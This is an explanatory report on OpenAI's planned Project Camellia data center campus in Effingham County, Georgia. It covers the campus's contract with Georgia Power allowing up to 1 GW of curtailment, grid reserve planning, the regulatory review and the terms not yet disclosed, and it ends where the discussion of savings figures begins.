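# Project Camellia's 1-gigawatt curtailment commitment under OpenAI's Grid Protectors Program

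## How a utility meets peak demand, and where curtailment fits

Project Camellia is a data center campus that OpenAI plans to build in Effingham County, Georgia. It would need about 3.2 gigawatts (GW) of power, enough for more than 2 million American homes according to the Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia power grid projects helping fuel data center development* (2026). Georgia Power (2026), the utility that will serve the campus, announced in July 2026 that it had a 25-year agreement with OpenAI under which it may cut that supply by up to 1 GW when the grid is under strain. In November 2026, OpenAI made Camellia the first site in its Grid Protectors Program.

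Utilities call this kind of temporary cut in power use "curtailment." "Demand response" is the broader term for any arrangement in which customers use less power when supply is short. The value of a promise to curtail depends on how a utility prepares for its hours of highest demand and what it does when those preparations fall short.

### Power and energy

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant produces electricity or a customer draws it. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, equal to one megawatt sustained for one hour. WUNC News (2026) reported that Duke Energy, the largest utility in the neighboring Carolinas, supplied a record 37,308 MWh in one hour of winter 2026. Its customers therefore drew an average of 37,308 MW during that hour.

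Camellia would use 76,800 MWh in a day at full power (3,200 MW times 24 hours). If Georgia Power cut its supply by 1,000 MW for four hours on a freezing morning, the campus would go without 4,000 MWh, about 5% of its energy for the day, but its power draw would fall by nearly a third during those hours. This helps at the peak because the grid is then short of power rather than energy.

### Why a grid is sized for its worst hours

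Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, and storage such as batteries can so far cover only part of any gap. A utility therefore needs enough capacity to meet peak demand, the highest level of use on its system. Capacity is the power its plants and batteries can supply at one time, plus the power its curtailable customers can free up. Much of that capacity sits idle for most of the year.

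Georgia Power's *2025 Integrated Resource Plan* (2025), the long-range plan that the company files with its state regulator every three years, lists fifteen oil-burning turbines at two plants, McManus and Wilson, all in service since 1972 or 1973. Together they can supply 840 MW in winter. Yet oil-fired plants of every kind produced less than 1% of the energy that went to the company's retail customers in 2024. Turbines that run so little are useful mainly on the few days when supply is tight, and a customer who reliably switched off on those days would serve much the same purpose.

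Electricity demand in Georgia is hardest to meet on summer afternoons, because of air conditioning, and on cold winter mornings, when people are getting up and using electric heating. Georgia Power (2014) reported that its customers set a winter record of about 16,859 MW between 7 and 8 a.m. on 7 January 2014, during the lowest temperatures of the week. On 17 January 2024, its parent, Southern Company, recorded a winter peak of 39,934 MW across its system, which also includes utilities in Alabama and Mississippi. *Bitter cold will test Georgia’s power grid. Utilities say they’re ready* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that this peak also came in the morning.

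Georgia Power now treats winter as the riskier season, for reasons of both supply and demand. Winter peaks in ordinary weather have moved closer to summer ones. Severe cold can push demand far higher, and in recent storms it has kept demand high through the night. Plants break down in the cold, and solar panels, a growing share of the fleet, produce little or nothing around dawn. The company also relies more on natural gas than it used to, and it cannot count on neighbors having power to sell.

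### The reserve margin

To cover these risks, a utility keeps more capacity than it expects to need. The reserve margin is that extra capacity as a percentage of expected peak demand, so a utility that expects a peak of 20,000 MW and wants a margin of 26% must have 25,200 MW available. Georgia Power bases its margin on the expected peak in a year with normal weather, so a harsh winter uses up part of the margin even if no plants fail.

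Georgia Power sets its target margin by simulation. A computer model runs through the year hour by hour many times, varying the weather, errors in the demand forecast and random plant breakdowns, and counts the days on which customers would lose power because capacity ran out. Utilities commonly accept no more than 0.1 such days a year, or one event in ten years. In Georgia Power's latest study, the target margins then in force across the Southern system, 26% in winter and 16.25% in summer, resulted in one event in eight years. The company asked to keep the winter target and raise the summer one to 20%. A settlement document in the Georgia Public Service Commission's docket provides for approval of both targets, and the commission approved the plan in July 2025, according to Georgia Power's *Georgia Public Service Commission approves plan* (2025).

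Georgia Power's reserve margin is 25.13% in winter and 19.09% in summer, slightly below the system target, because Southern's utilities share their reserves and do not all peak at the same time.

### When supply runs short

Even a sound reserve margin leaves some bad mornings. A utility short of power then works through a series of steps, from those that customers never notice to those that leave them in the dark. It starts with operating reserves: plants already running below full output, or standing by to start. It buys power from neighboring utilities. It calls on interruptible customers, who have agreed in advance to be cut off or to cut back. It appeals to the public, as Duke did in winter 2026 when it asked customers to turn down their thermostats and leave power-hungry appliances off. Last come rotating outages, in which, as FERC (2023) explains, grid operators temporarily disconnect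 a percentage of demand to keep the whole system stable. (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets.)

The order of the middle steps varies. MISO runs the grid across much of the Midwest and part of the South. Its *Operating Procedures* (2022) group demand management, reserves, emergency purchases and public appeals in one alert stage and put rotating outages in the next. In Georgia Power's planning model, the utility first buys power from its neighbors, then calls on interruptible customers, and cuts power to other customers only if that is not enough.

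FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility on Georgia's northern border, went through this sequence. On the morning of 23 December, TVA's plants were failing as demand climbed, and by 6:12 a.m. it had declared the highest of three levels of energy emergency. Emergency power from four neighbors, including Southern, delayed customer outages for a few hours. Then PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic, had to halve its 500 MW delivery because one of its own lines had reached its limit. By 10:31 a.m. TVA had lost 6,500 MW of generation to unplanned outages, and for the first time in its history it ordered cuts to customers' supply, equal to about 5% of its peak load, or an estimated 1,500 MW or more. It restored service a little over two hours later but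 had to cut customers off again the next morning.

Southern did not cut off customers, but it issued emergency alerts and borrowed emergency power from Florida Power & Light early on 24 December, the morning of its own peak. Later it sent emergency power to other utilities, AJC reported. Utilities across the Southeast cut more than 5,400 MW. This was the largest controlled cut on record in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States and Canada.

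The second step, buying power from neighbors, works when the shortage is local, but a storm that covers half a continent, as Elliott did, leaves every utility short at once. Curtailment at a site on the utility's own system does not depend on a neighbor having power to spare. A 1,000 MW curtailment would equal about two-thirds of the power TVA cut to its customers that morning.

### Firm and interruptible load

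Utilities plan to serve firm load, which includes homes, hospitals and most businesses, at all times. A utility that cuts these customers off has failed to do its job. Interruptible load belongs to customers who have agreed to let the utility reduce their power use under set terms, usually for a payment or a lower rate.

Georgia Power's model counts a day as one of lost load only if firm load goes unserved. If the company calls on every interruptible customer to cut back one morning and keeps everyone else supplied, that does not count as a failure. Planners can therefore treat an interruptible customer as a substitute for a power plant, provided the customer cuts back when called.

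Georgia Power has had little interruptible load so far. Its 2025 plan lists two interruptible programs. One has 92.1 MW, and the other, which adjusts household thermostats, has 29 MW in winter and 34.1 MW in summer. The utility also reduces demand in other ways, including hourly prices that rise when power is scarce and small reductions in voltage, and in January 2025 it opened another program for customers with curtailable load. OpenAI's 1,000 MW is about eight times the winter total of the two interruptible programs. This comparison somewhat overstates Camellia's relative size, because Georgia Power has already adjusted the program figures for how much they add to reliability, while the 1,000 MW is a contractual maximum.

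The thermostat program also illustrates how much more power a data center can free up than a household can. Georgia Power's goal was 37 MW from 50,000 devices, or about three-quarters of a kilowatt each. At that rate, freeing up 1,000 MW would take about 1.35 million thermostats, and the company has 2.8 million customers of all kinds.

Data centers also draw power more steadily than households. A household's use rises and falls with the weather and the time of day, and its average draw over a year is a small fraction of its highest. Engineers call that fraction the load factor. A data center's load factor is high because its computers and cooling run day and night. Georgia Power writes that many of its new large customers operate around the clock and so need a substantial amount of generation at all hours. A steady load of 3,200 MW adds that full amount to the peak whenever the peak comes,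 at dawn in January or late on an August afternoon. It also means there is always something to curtail, whereas a thermostat program can free up power only if the heating or air conditioning is on.

At full size, Camellia's demand would equal about a fifth of Georgia Power's own peak, which the company's 2025 plan put at 16.3 GW for the winter of 2024/2025. The company expected the peak to reach 24.5 GW by the winter of 2030/2031 and attributed the increase largely to new customers like Camellia.

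### Who plans the grid in Georgia

In much of the United States, one company generates power, another delivers it and an independent operator runs a market between them. Georgia has kept the older model, in which one utility both generates and delivers power. Georgia Power, a regulated monopoly with customers in nearly all of the state's 159 counties, forecasts demand, decides what capacity it needs, owns all or part of 136 generating units and buys more power under long-term contracts. But the state also has 41 customer-owned electric cooperatives, and a large new customer, such as a data center, can often choose its supplier before it connects.

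Southern Company owns Georgia Power outright. Southern's electric companies run their plants as a single fleet, starting the cheapest available ones first regardless of which company owns them. They also have lines to 12 outside utilities. But each company is still responsible for having enough capacity for its own customers. A gigawatt of curtailment in Effingham County could therefore help the whole Southern system on a morning when supply is tight, but Georgia Power must plan for Camellia.

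Georgia Power is a monopoly, so the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), a body of five elected members, regulates it in place of competition. The PSC sets the company's rates, reviews and decides on its long-range plan, and must certify new generating capacity. Customers generally pay for PSC-approved plants through their bills, so they can save money when Georgia Power avoids building one. PSC staff also review the company's contracts with very large customers, including OpenAI.

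This structure determines what kind of deal a curtailment commitment can be. PJM holds capacity auctions in which power plants and customers willing to curtail offer megawatts for a future year. The auction produces a public price, and published rules set out how PJM tests sellers and what they pay if they fail to deliver. Georgia has no such auction. FERC's *Electric Power Markets*, an older guide that is still accurate on this point, classes the Southeast as a bilateral market, where utilities own their plants and nearly all sales of physical power are deals between two parties. A newer trading platform, the Southeast Energy Exchange Market, has not changed that. According to a commissioner's statement published by FERC, its members designed it as a voluntary electronic system to make bilateral trades easier.

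Georgia has no capacity market where OpenAI could sell its 1,000 MW. OpenAI has instead made a bilateral contract with Georgia Power, which is both its electricity supplier and the only buyer. No auction has set a price for the commitment. The contract, rather than a market rulebook, governs how often Georgia Power may call for curtailment, how much warning it must give and what OpenAI owes if the campus does not respond.

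## What the agreement provides, and what has not been made public

Georgia Power filed that contract with the PSC on 27 August 2026 and marked all of it a trade secret. Public information about the curtailment comes from the two companies' announcements. Two short public filings about the contract, one by Georgia Power and one by Georgia Power jointly with PSC staff, contain nothing on curtailment.

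### The known terms

The signed contract is for 3,210 MW, according to the cover letter from Georgia Power's director of regulatory affairs, Haswell (2026), in *Georgia Power Company's 2022 Rate Case, Docket No. 44280*. The companies round this to 3,200 MW or 3.2 GW. The power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), which announced the project on 22 July.

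The remaining terms come from Georgia Power's announcement of the same day. The agreement runs for 25 years. OpenAI will provide up to 1,000 MW of what the companies call "flexible demand response," and Georgia Power may reduce the energy it delivers to the campus "during certain times" to keep the grid stable and reliable.

| Term | What is public | Source | In the August filings? |
|---|---|---|---|
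| Power supply | 3,210 MW | Haswell | Yes |
| Delivery | In phases, 2028 to 2032 | OpenAI | No |
| Length | 25 years | Georgia Power | No |
| Curtailment | Up to 1,000 MW | Georgia Power | No |
| When | "During certain times" | Georgia Power | No |

Both companies have given the same 1,000 MW figure since July, so there is little reason to doubt that the term exists. In an August statement carried by the trade publication tedmag, Georgia Power also treated it as part of the contract it filed with the PSC. But outsiders have seen only the companies' paraphrases of the term.

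The words "up to" make 1,000 MW the maximum cut. Georgia Power might ask for a smaller cut on a given day, or OpenAI might be required to cut less when the campus is running below full power. Neither company has announced a minimum.

OpenAI has committed to reduce the campus's power use but has not offered to send power from the campus to the grid. During a full 1,000 MW cut, Camellia would still draw about 2,200 MW. *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026) compares the campus's full demand to the output of three nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle, near Augusta. By that measure, the curtailed campus would still need the output of about two.

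### When Georgia Power could call for a cut

The companies have given several descriptions of when a cut would happen, which could leave readers with quite different ideas of how often to expect one.

Georgia Power's phrase "during certain times" sets no condition. Elsewhere in the July announcement, the company refers to times of high demand, and its August statement says "periods of high demand." Taken literally, that includes many hot afternoons when the utility has enough power for everyone. A right that broad might let Georgia Power call for a cut just to avoid running an expensive plant.

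OpenAI's July post instead emphasizes the order of curtailment. The company wrote that Camellia would be among the first data centers designed to reduce their consumption "before residential customers are impacted during periods of high demand." Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) reported the promise in similar terms. Under this promise, the campus would be curtailed first and households later, if at all. Georgia Power's planning model already curtails interruptible customers before firm load, so the promise gives households no new priority, but it does add a very large customer that would be curtailed before them.

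The July promise also leaves parts of that order unclear. OpenAI mentioned residential customers but not hospitals, shops or factories. It did not explain what would happen in a shortage larger than 1,000 MW. Georgia Power might cut the campus's other 2,200 MW before it cut off any homes, or it might treat that load as firm, with the same claim to service as everyone else.

The two accounts also differ on who would make the cut. OpenAI says the campus reduces its use "proactively," which suggests that OpenAI's own operators or software would do it, while Georgia Power says the utility reduces delivery. Both could be true if Georgia Power sends an instruction and OpenAI carries it out.

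By November, OpenAI was describing cuts in power use as an emergency measure. *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* describes cuts when a grid is "under strain," and its examples are a northern cold snap and a southern heat wave. Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, summarized the pledge as covering extreme weather and other emergencies. Such events are much rarer than periods of high demand. The examples fit Georgia imperfectly, since Georgia Power now considers winter its riskier season. But OpenAI was describing a national program, so the passage isn't evidence that the Camellia commitment is weaker in winter than in summer.

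All of these descriptions would fit reasonably well with a clause that let Georgia Power call for a cut whenever its reserves fell below a set level. They would also fit a clause that required a declared emergency, if "high demand" is read loosely, but that clause would give the utility far fewer chances to call for a cut.

### From the first filing to the November launch

Kann reports that Georgia Power first filed the contract on 15 July 2026, a week before the public heard of it. Under rules the PSC adopted in 2025, the utility must submit any contract with a data center of more than 100 MW at least 30 days before signing it. The commission must review these contracts but does not have to vote on them, according to The Current (2026), a news site covering coastal Georgia.

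The 25-year agreement was still a draft under review when the companies announced the project on 22 July. In its post, OpenAI used the more exact wording "we are contracting with Georgia Power Company."

The review was due to end on 14 August. The day before, the PSC's director of utilities, Tom Bond, told commissioners that his staff would object unless Georgia Power agreed to certain changes. Georgia Power then filed for an extension, which gave the staff until 26 August.

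Official documents from late August give the filing date as 27 July instead of 15 July. The heading of the joint statement published by the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) describes the contract as "deemed filed" on 27 July. Thirty days from that date is 26 August, so the change was probably meant to restart the 30-day period. It does not seem to mark a separate deal.

Staff and Georgia Power submitted the joint statement on 26 August, about an hour before the 4 p.m. deadline (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*). Strictly speaking, staff only did not object, though newspapers called this an approval. In a letter accompanying the signed contract, Haswell wrote the next day that it "was deemed approved." The companies have not announced when they signed, but if Georgia Power followed the 30-day rule, they did so on 26 or 27 August.

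The joint statement deals mainly with future rates and who pays if data centers leave early. The headline figure did not change between July and August, but the draft and the signed contract are both secret, so nobody outside the review can tell whether the curtailment clause did.

OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program on 2 November, more than two months after the contract took its final form.

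### What the Grid Protectors launch added

For Camellia, the launch of the Grid Protectors Program only gave an existing commitment a name. Georgia Power had announced the 1,000 MW in July, and Geman describes the program as starting from "existing commitments" in Effingham County. OpenAI did not raise the figure or publish the conditions that would trigger curtailment, the notice period, or a limit on curtailment hours.

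The new part was OpenAI's pledge to seek similar arrangements for its future campuses, working with utilities, regulators and policymakers. According to Geman, the pledge covers American campuses that OpenAI develops directly, so it would not automatically apply to computing power that OpenAI rents in other companies' data centers. The terms will vary by campus, and OpenAI will announce them as it settles them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026) mentions no second site.

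OpenAI also said it would agree with each utility on the size of the reduction, how fast the campus must make it and how long it must last. For Camellia, it has published the size but not the speed or duration.

John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that the initiative reflected a shift in the industry's thinking, along with better technology and feedback from communities. He said that about a year earlier he had heard another large data center company defend "the five nines," the idea that a data center must be available 99.999% of the time, but he did not think anyone still defended it. The standard allows just over five minutes of downtime a year, so a company that applied it to every computer on a campus could not agree to switch some of them off for a whole morning. McCarrick was therefore describing a real concession, at least for some kinds of computing.

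OpenAI also acknowledged that flexibility cannot replace investment in new power supply and transmission. Its launch post repeated Georgia Power's projections of savings for other customers, which are based on all of the utility's large-load contracts and on expected growth.

### The comparison with 700,000 homes

OpenAI estimates, according to Newsroom America, that 1,000 MW would meet the average demand of about 700,000 homes, more than Boston and Washington, D.C., have combined. That averages 1.43 kilowatts (kW) per home, or about 12,500 kWh a year (1,040 kWh a month).

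This is close to the figure Georgia's regulators use. The joint statement describes a typical residential customer as using an average of 1,000 kWh a month, or 12,000 kWh a year. That is an average of 1.37 kW, so 1,000 MW would cover 730,000 such homes, slightly more than OpenAI claimed.

However, the 1,000 kWh figure is a round number for modeling bills, and Kann and Swartz point out that many customers use far more, especially in summer. If the true average were 1,250 kWh a month, the same gigawatt would cover about 584,000 homes. OpenAI's comparison is sound as a rough guide to average use.

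A yearly average understates how much electricity homes use in the hours when Georgia Power would want the power. It includes mild spring nights when a house runs little more than a refrigerator. On a freezing morning, electric heating comes on in many homes at once, and water heaters and kitchens add to the demand. If each home then drew three times its yearly average, or about 4.3 kW, the gigawatt would cover about 233,000 homes, a third of the advertised number. The factor of three is only an illustration, since the real one depends on the weather and on how many homes heat with electricity. But the gigawatt covers fewer homes as each one uses more, and it covers the fewest in the emergencies that OpenAI used as its examples.

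The comparison also holds only while the cut lasts. A full 1-gigawatt cut lasting four hours would free up 4,000 MWh, about as much energy as 320 homes use in a year, based on OpenAI's figure for an average home.

### The site and its permits

OpenAI has yet to build the Project Camellia campus. The site is in the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub near Rincon, on land already zoned for industry and previously planned for warehouses. The site plan shows six data center buildings, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026). OpenAI puts the cost of the project at $20 billion.

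The county's review is separate from the PSC's. On 26 August, the day PSC staff cleared the power contract, the Coastal Regional Commission of Georgia released its final report on the project's likely effects on traffic, the environment and public services. County Manager Tim Callanan said this report was the last thing the county needed before it could approve a preliminary site plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved for Effingham center* (2026).

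County commissioners postponed their vote on the site plan on 3 November, then approved it unanimously on 17 November despite strong opposition from some residents. The site plan covers about 1,400 acres. The project needs more approvals before construction, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). At the 17 November meeting, commissioners also postponed until January a proposed moratorium on future data centers, as Van Brimmer (2026) also reports in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*.

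The outstanding approvals include federal permission to alter 72 acres of wetlands, which OpenAI needs before it can build the data center, according to Landers (2026) in *OpenAI data center would fill 72 acres of wetlands*. Opponents may also have filed a lawsuit alleging a conflict with local standards. *Effingham County Commission Approves Preliminary Site Plan* (Focal News, 2026) mentions one, but Focal News is a small outlet and the article gives no court or case name.

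A project representative told commissioners on 3 November that the plan before them was preliminary and that many engineering details would follow in the development plan, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026). OpenAI had written in July that significant work remained on the project's phasing, design, financing and operating model. These choices matter for curtailment because the layout of the electrical equipment, the amount of backup power and the kind of computing in each building all affect how much power the campus can shed and how fast. OpenAI has committed to a maximum reduction but has not publicly settled how the campus will achieve it.

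### What the companies have promised to publish

In the joint statement, Georgia Power agreed to file a public summary of the OpenAI contract within 10 days (by 5 September 2026). For later contracts, it will file a summary when it submits the contract for review. It also agreed to report publicly twice a year on its large-load data center customers, with an overview of how the portfolio is performing and an operational update.

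As of early December 2026, public searches find neither the summary nor a first report. Georgia Power may still have met the deadline, because a document can go unnoticed in a regulator's docket. The first report may not be due yet, since the joint statement sets no starting date and six months from 26 August falls in late February 2027.

The summary is the most likely place for new facts about the curtailment, but Georgia Power would not have to include any, because the joint statement does not list what a summary must cover. A page giving the size of the load, the length of the contract and a general description of the financial guarantees could satisfy the joint statement. The twice-yearly reports might eventually be more useful, if Georgia Power treats calls for curtailment as part of an operational update.

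OpenAI has separately promised to have an independent firm audit the project every year against the commitments in its July post, and to release the results. One of those commitments is to reduce power use before residents are affected, so a thorough auditor would have to check whether Georgia Power had called for cuts and whether the campus had made them. There will be little to audit on that point until the first power arrives in 2028.

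Haswell justified the secrecy by saying that the terms are sensitive and contain competitive information, and wrote that a nondisclosure agreement covers the contract. Other data center developers negotiating with Georgia Power would like to see prices and guarantees. The notice period for a cut seems less useful to a competitor. But the trade-secret claim covers the whole document, and Georgia Power did not file a version with only the sensitive parts redacted.

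### What remains undisclosed

The biggest gap in the public information is what triggers a curtailment. The contract may tie it to a forecast, a level of reserves or a declared emergency, or it may leave the decision to Georgia Power.

Georgia Power and OpenAI have not disclosed the notice period either. During the December 2022 storm, TVA first cut power to customers a little over four hours after declaring its highest emergency level. Its plants were failing during those hours. A customer entitled to an hour's notice could have helped that morning, but one entitled to a full day's notice could have helped only if TVA had called the day before, based on a forecast.

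The agreement may limit how long each cut can last, how many cuts Georgia Power can call, and how many hours they can total in a year. At full power, Camellia would use about 28 million MWh a year, and curtailing the full gigawatt for a hundred hours would reduce that by 100,000 MWh, or less than 0.4%. A hundred hours would cover twenty-five four-hour morning cuts, which is probably more than Georgia Power would need in most winters. Twenty hours would cover five such mornings, and one bad winter could use them up. The limit on a single cut could matter just as much, because severe cold has lately kept demand high through the night, and a four-hour cut that began at midnight would end before the morning peak.

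The companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI gets the usual payment or lower rate in return for curtailment. OpenAI has said it will pay the full cost of its service, but it could still receive a credit, since the credit would pay for something OpenAI supplies. OpenAI may instead have accepted the term without a credit to get so much power so soon. It is also unknown how a curtailment would affect the minimum bill, which a large-load customer must pay each billing period however little power it uses.

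The penalty for failing to respond is also unclear. It might be a charge for each megawatt not curtailed or the loss of a discount, or the failure might count as a breach of the whole contract. Georgia Power says it will "have the ability" to reduce delivery. This may mean that it can cut part of the supply with its own equipment, which would make it less dependent on penalties, or only that it has a contractual right to ask for a reduction.

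It is unknown whether the contract allows, requires or forbids OpenAI to meet its commitment with on-site batteries or generators. In its July announcement, Georgia Power referred to OpenAI reducing "its power use" in one sentence and to the utility reducing "energy delivered" in the next. These differ if the campus has batteries or generators, because OpenAI could then take 1,000 MW less from the grid while its computers ran as before. That would help Georgia Power just as much, but it would depend on fuel, battery charge and air permits.

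Finally, the companies have not said when the 25-year term begins or how much curtailment comes with each phase. The term would end in 2051 if it runs from signature, or in 2053 if it runs from the first delivery of power. Suppose the power arrives in five equal steps of 640 MW, one a year from 2028. If the curtailment grows in proportion, Georgia Power could call on 200 MW in 2028 and another 200 MW each year, reaching the full 1,000 MW in 2032. If OpenAI instead has to curtail everything it draws up to 1,000 MW, Georgia Power could call on 640 MW in 2028 and the full 1,000 MW in 2029.

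## The case made by OpenAI and Georgia Power

OpenAI and Georgia Power argue that Camellia will leave the utility's other customers better off than they would be without it. They say the campus will draw less power when power is scarce, and OpenAI will pay enough to hold down everyone else's rates. The companies usually make these points together, but their published dollar figures cover only what large customers pay.

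### The main claims

The companies first claim that Camellia will give up power before households do. If the campus is running at full power, a shortage of less than 1,000 MW could occur without any household losing power.

Georgia Power also says the commitment will let it "invest in fewer new generation resources to serve future growth," which would save customers money in the long term. With the curtailment, the company might need capacity for only 2,200 MW of Camellia's 3,200 MW of demand at the peak. Any plants the utility avoids would probably be ones it has not yet asked to build, because the PSC had already certified about 10,000 MW of new capacity in December 2025, seven months before the companies announced the deal.

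OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service that the campus needs. The main tool for this is the minimum bill. Under the PSC's order, which the environmental group NRDC (2026) quotes in a letter opposing the contract, a large-load customer pays its normal rates or a minimum amount, whichever is higher, in each billing period. The minimum is meant to recover the cost of the plants and transmission lines that serve such customers. Southern Company told investors in 2026 that the minimum bill was "designed to recover all of the costs introduced into the system."

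Georgia Public Service Commission staff, who have read the secret contract, provide the best outside support for this claim. In a joint statement published by the commission, they confirmed that the contract follows its rules and "is designed to protect" smaller customers from the costs of adding large ones, subject to the conditions in the statement.

OpenAI goes further and argues that data centers can reduce other customers' costs. Geman reports that the company says AI's steady demand spreads the cost of the grid over more sales, while flexibility curbs demand at busy times. Suppose a campus pays $3 billion a year and adds $2.5 billion to the utility's annual costs. The remaining $500 million helps pay for plants and lines the utility would have needed anyway, so other customers can pay that much less. Curtailment helps further if it lets the utility build less, and it would reduce sales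 only slightly if the cuts were rare. But the argument depends on the campus paying more than it adds in costs. If it added $3.5 billion instead, other customers would have to cover the $500 million shortfall.

Georgia Power describes the commitment as "among the largest single-facility demand response commitments in the country." It has not published a list for comparison, but the claim is plausible because few single sites use 1,000 MW, and most demand response programs combine many customers to reach their size. OpenAI has not yet built the campus, so the claim refers only to the size of the promised reduction.

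### The limit OpenAI puts on its own claim

OpenAI acknowledges that flexibility cannot replace investment in new power supply and transmission. Camellia would still need about 2,200 MW while cutting the full 1 GW. OpenAI cited a projection that American data center capacity will exceed 100 GW by 2030. If all those data centers could cut their load by about 31%, as Camellia would, utilities would still have to supply about 69 GW during an emergency.

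### What OpenAI gains

Curtailment could get a data center connected to the grid sooner, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* gives as a benefit of the Grid Protectors Program. A utility that must serve a campus at full power even when the grid is most strained may have to finish new plants and lines first. If the campus can cut back at those times, the utility may be able to start serving it earlier.

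Varun Sivaram, founder of the startup Emerald AI, made the general case for flexible data centers to Fortune (2025). He compared the grid to a highway with a rush hour of only a few hours a month, and argued that most of the electricity AI needs is already there. Sivaram has an interest in this argument because his business depends on data centers wanting to be flexible. The argument only partly fits Georgia, where Georgia Power says it needs a great deal of new capacity even with flexible customers. Neither OpenAI nor Georgia Power said in its announcements that the curtailment commitment had gotten Camellia its power sooner.

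OpenAI also needs local consent. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios in July that companies would get approval for such projects only by "doing right by these communities." The week before, New York's governor signed an order aimed at a one-year moratorium on new data centers by large technology companies. A promise to cut power to the campus before homes directly addresses residents' fear that a data center will compete with them for electricity.

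In Effingham County, though, OpenAI has offered mostly money. It promised $80 million in community benefits over the life of the project, on top of taxes, and up to $71 million in credits for Georgia students to use Codex, its coding tool. The county's development authority agreed on 31 August to pass $21 million to the county and $9 million to the schools, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026). The school board voted the same day to cut its property tax rate by about a tenth. Residents objected that the authority had not let them speak before it voted.

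Lawmakers and regulators may give OpenAI another reason to volunteer. Geman reports that a Senate permitting bill would explicitly allow states to require data centers to limit their power use as a condition of grid service. FERC has also told grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, with provisions that promote flexibility. Georgia has no independent grid operator, so the FERC action probably would not apply to Camellia directly, but the Senate bill could. A company with a working arrangement already in place would be better able to influence such rules, or at least to adapt to them.

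### What Georgia Power gains

The largest attraction for Georgia Power is probably the customer itself. The utility set out to attract data centers to increase its earnings, according to The Current's *Anatomy of a secret Coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026), and so helped create the demand that it would later have to serve. In October 2025, one of its executives gave a presentation on the economic benefits at the Effingham commissioners' annual retreat. On 30 October, the company arranged the first meeting between OpenAI and the county's development authority.

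That demand has grown quickly. *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reported that, according to Southern executives in July 2026, customers had already claimed more than all the new capacity the company had said it needed the year before. It also reported contracts for roughly 8,000 of the 10,000 MW that the PSC had approved. If that total did not yet include OpenAI, the Camellia contract would bring it to about 11,200 MW. A megawatt of contracted demand does not correspond exactly to a megawatt of generating capacity, but a utility this close to its limit has good reason to want a customer that can cut its use by 1,000 MW at the peak.

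Curtailment may also work against Georgia Power's interests. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on the money they invest in plants and lines, so the company earns no return on a plant it does not build. Curtailment still makes sense for Georgia Power if it lets the company sign up customers faster than it can build plants for them.

The PSC's staff had also pushed Georgia Power toward flexibility in a December 2025 settlement over the 10,000 MW expansion. According to Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*, the settlement required the utility to work with staff in approaching large customers about flexibility, including contract terms and "cost saving opportunities." The OpenAI commitment may have come out of those talks, although neither company has said so. The mention of cost savings makes it somewhat more likely that OpenAI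 receives a credit or a lower rate in return.

### From the Stargate pledge to Georgia

OpenAI promoted flexible data centers well before it announced Camellia. In a 2025 filing with FERC, it argued that data centers could support the grid in extreme heat or cold, and that cutting their consumption at peak demand could "trim the need" for new infrastructure. The company also referred to its own "Grid Flexibility Initiative."

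OpenAI turned the idea into a public pledge in January 2026. *Stargate Community* (2026) addressed the towns around OpenAI's Stargate campuses, part of a plan to build 10 GW of American AI infrastructure by 2029. OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy" so that its operations would not raise local electricity prices. It listed approaches it could take, depending on the site, including working with utilities to run campuses as flexible loads that would cut back when peak demand or stress on the grid was expected.

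This was a promise to develop strategies, and it did not specify an amount. OpenAI's examples from existing sites involved new supply instead of curtailment. In Wisconsin, its partners were working with the local utility on new generation, including solar power and batteries. In Michigan, the project would pay for new battery storage. In Texas, a partner planned to build generation and storage to supply most of one campus's power.

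The Georgia agreement added a 1-gigawatt commitment, a right for Georgia Power to call for cuts, and a 25-year contract. According to Geman, OpenAI presents the Grid Protectors Program as a move from aspirations to a practical framework. That is a fair description of Camellia, although most of the practical details are still not public.

### The audit and the Community Compact

OpenAI has promised local accountability for Camellia through the annual independent audit and a Georgia Community Compact, a document that will record the company's commitments and add new ones based on local priorities. OpenAI began collecting residents' views at an open house on 23 July, where they could question the project's engineers, according to The Current's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County* (2026).

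The July commitments include a promise to curtail the campus before households. The audit will check those commitments and the Compact will "memorialize" them, so both should cover curtailment, at least in general terms.

But that promise doesn't specify how many megawatts the campus would cut, what would trigger a cut, or how compliance would be tested. An auditor could find that OpenAI had kept it in any year when no household lost power, even if Georgia Power had never asked the campus to cut back. The auditor would need hourly records from Georgia Power, and probably a copy of the contract, to judge how the campus responded to actual requests. OpenAI did not say in July which firm would do the audit or what access it would have.

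The Compact could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI has said the Compact will contain specific commitments and clear accountability measures, so residents could ask the company to publish every call for curtailment and the campus's response. But residents may have other priorities, because the benefits of curtailment would be spread across Georgia Power's whole system, while traffic, water and property taxes affect Effingham County directly.

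### Where the savings figures come from

The most prominent figures in the companies' case are savings of about $950 million a year from 2029 to 2031, and of at least $15 a month for a typical home, but neither figure measures the value of curtailment.

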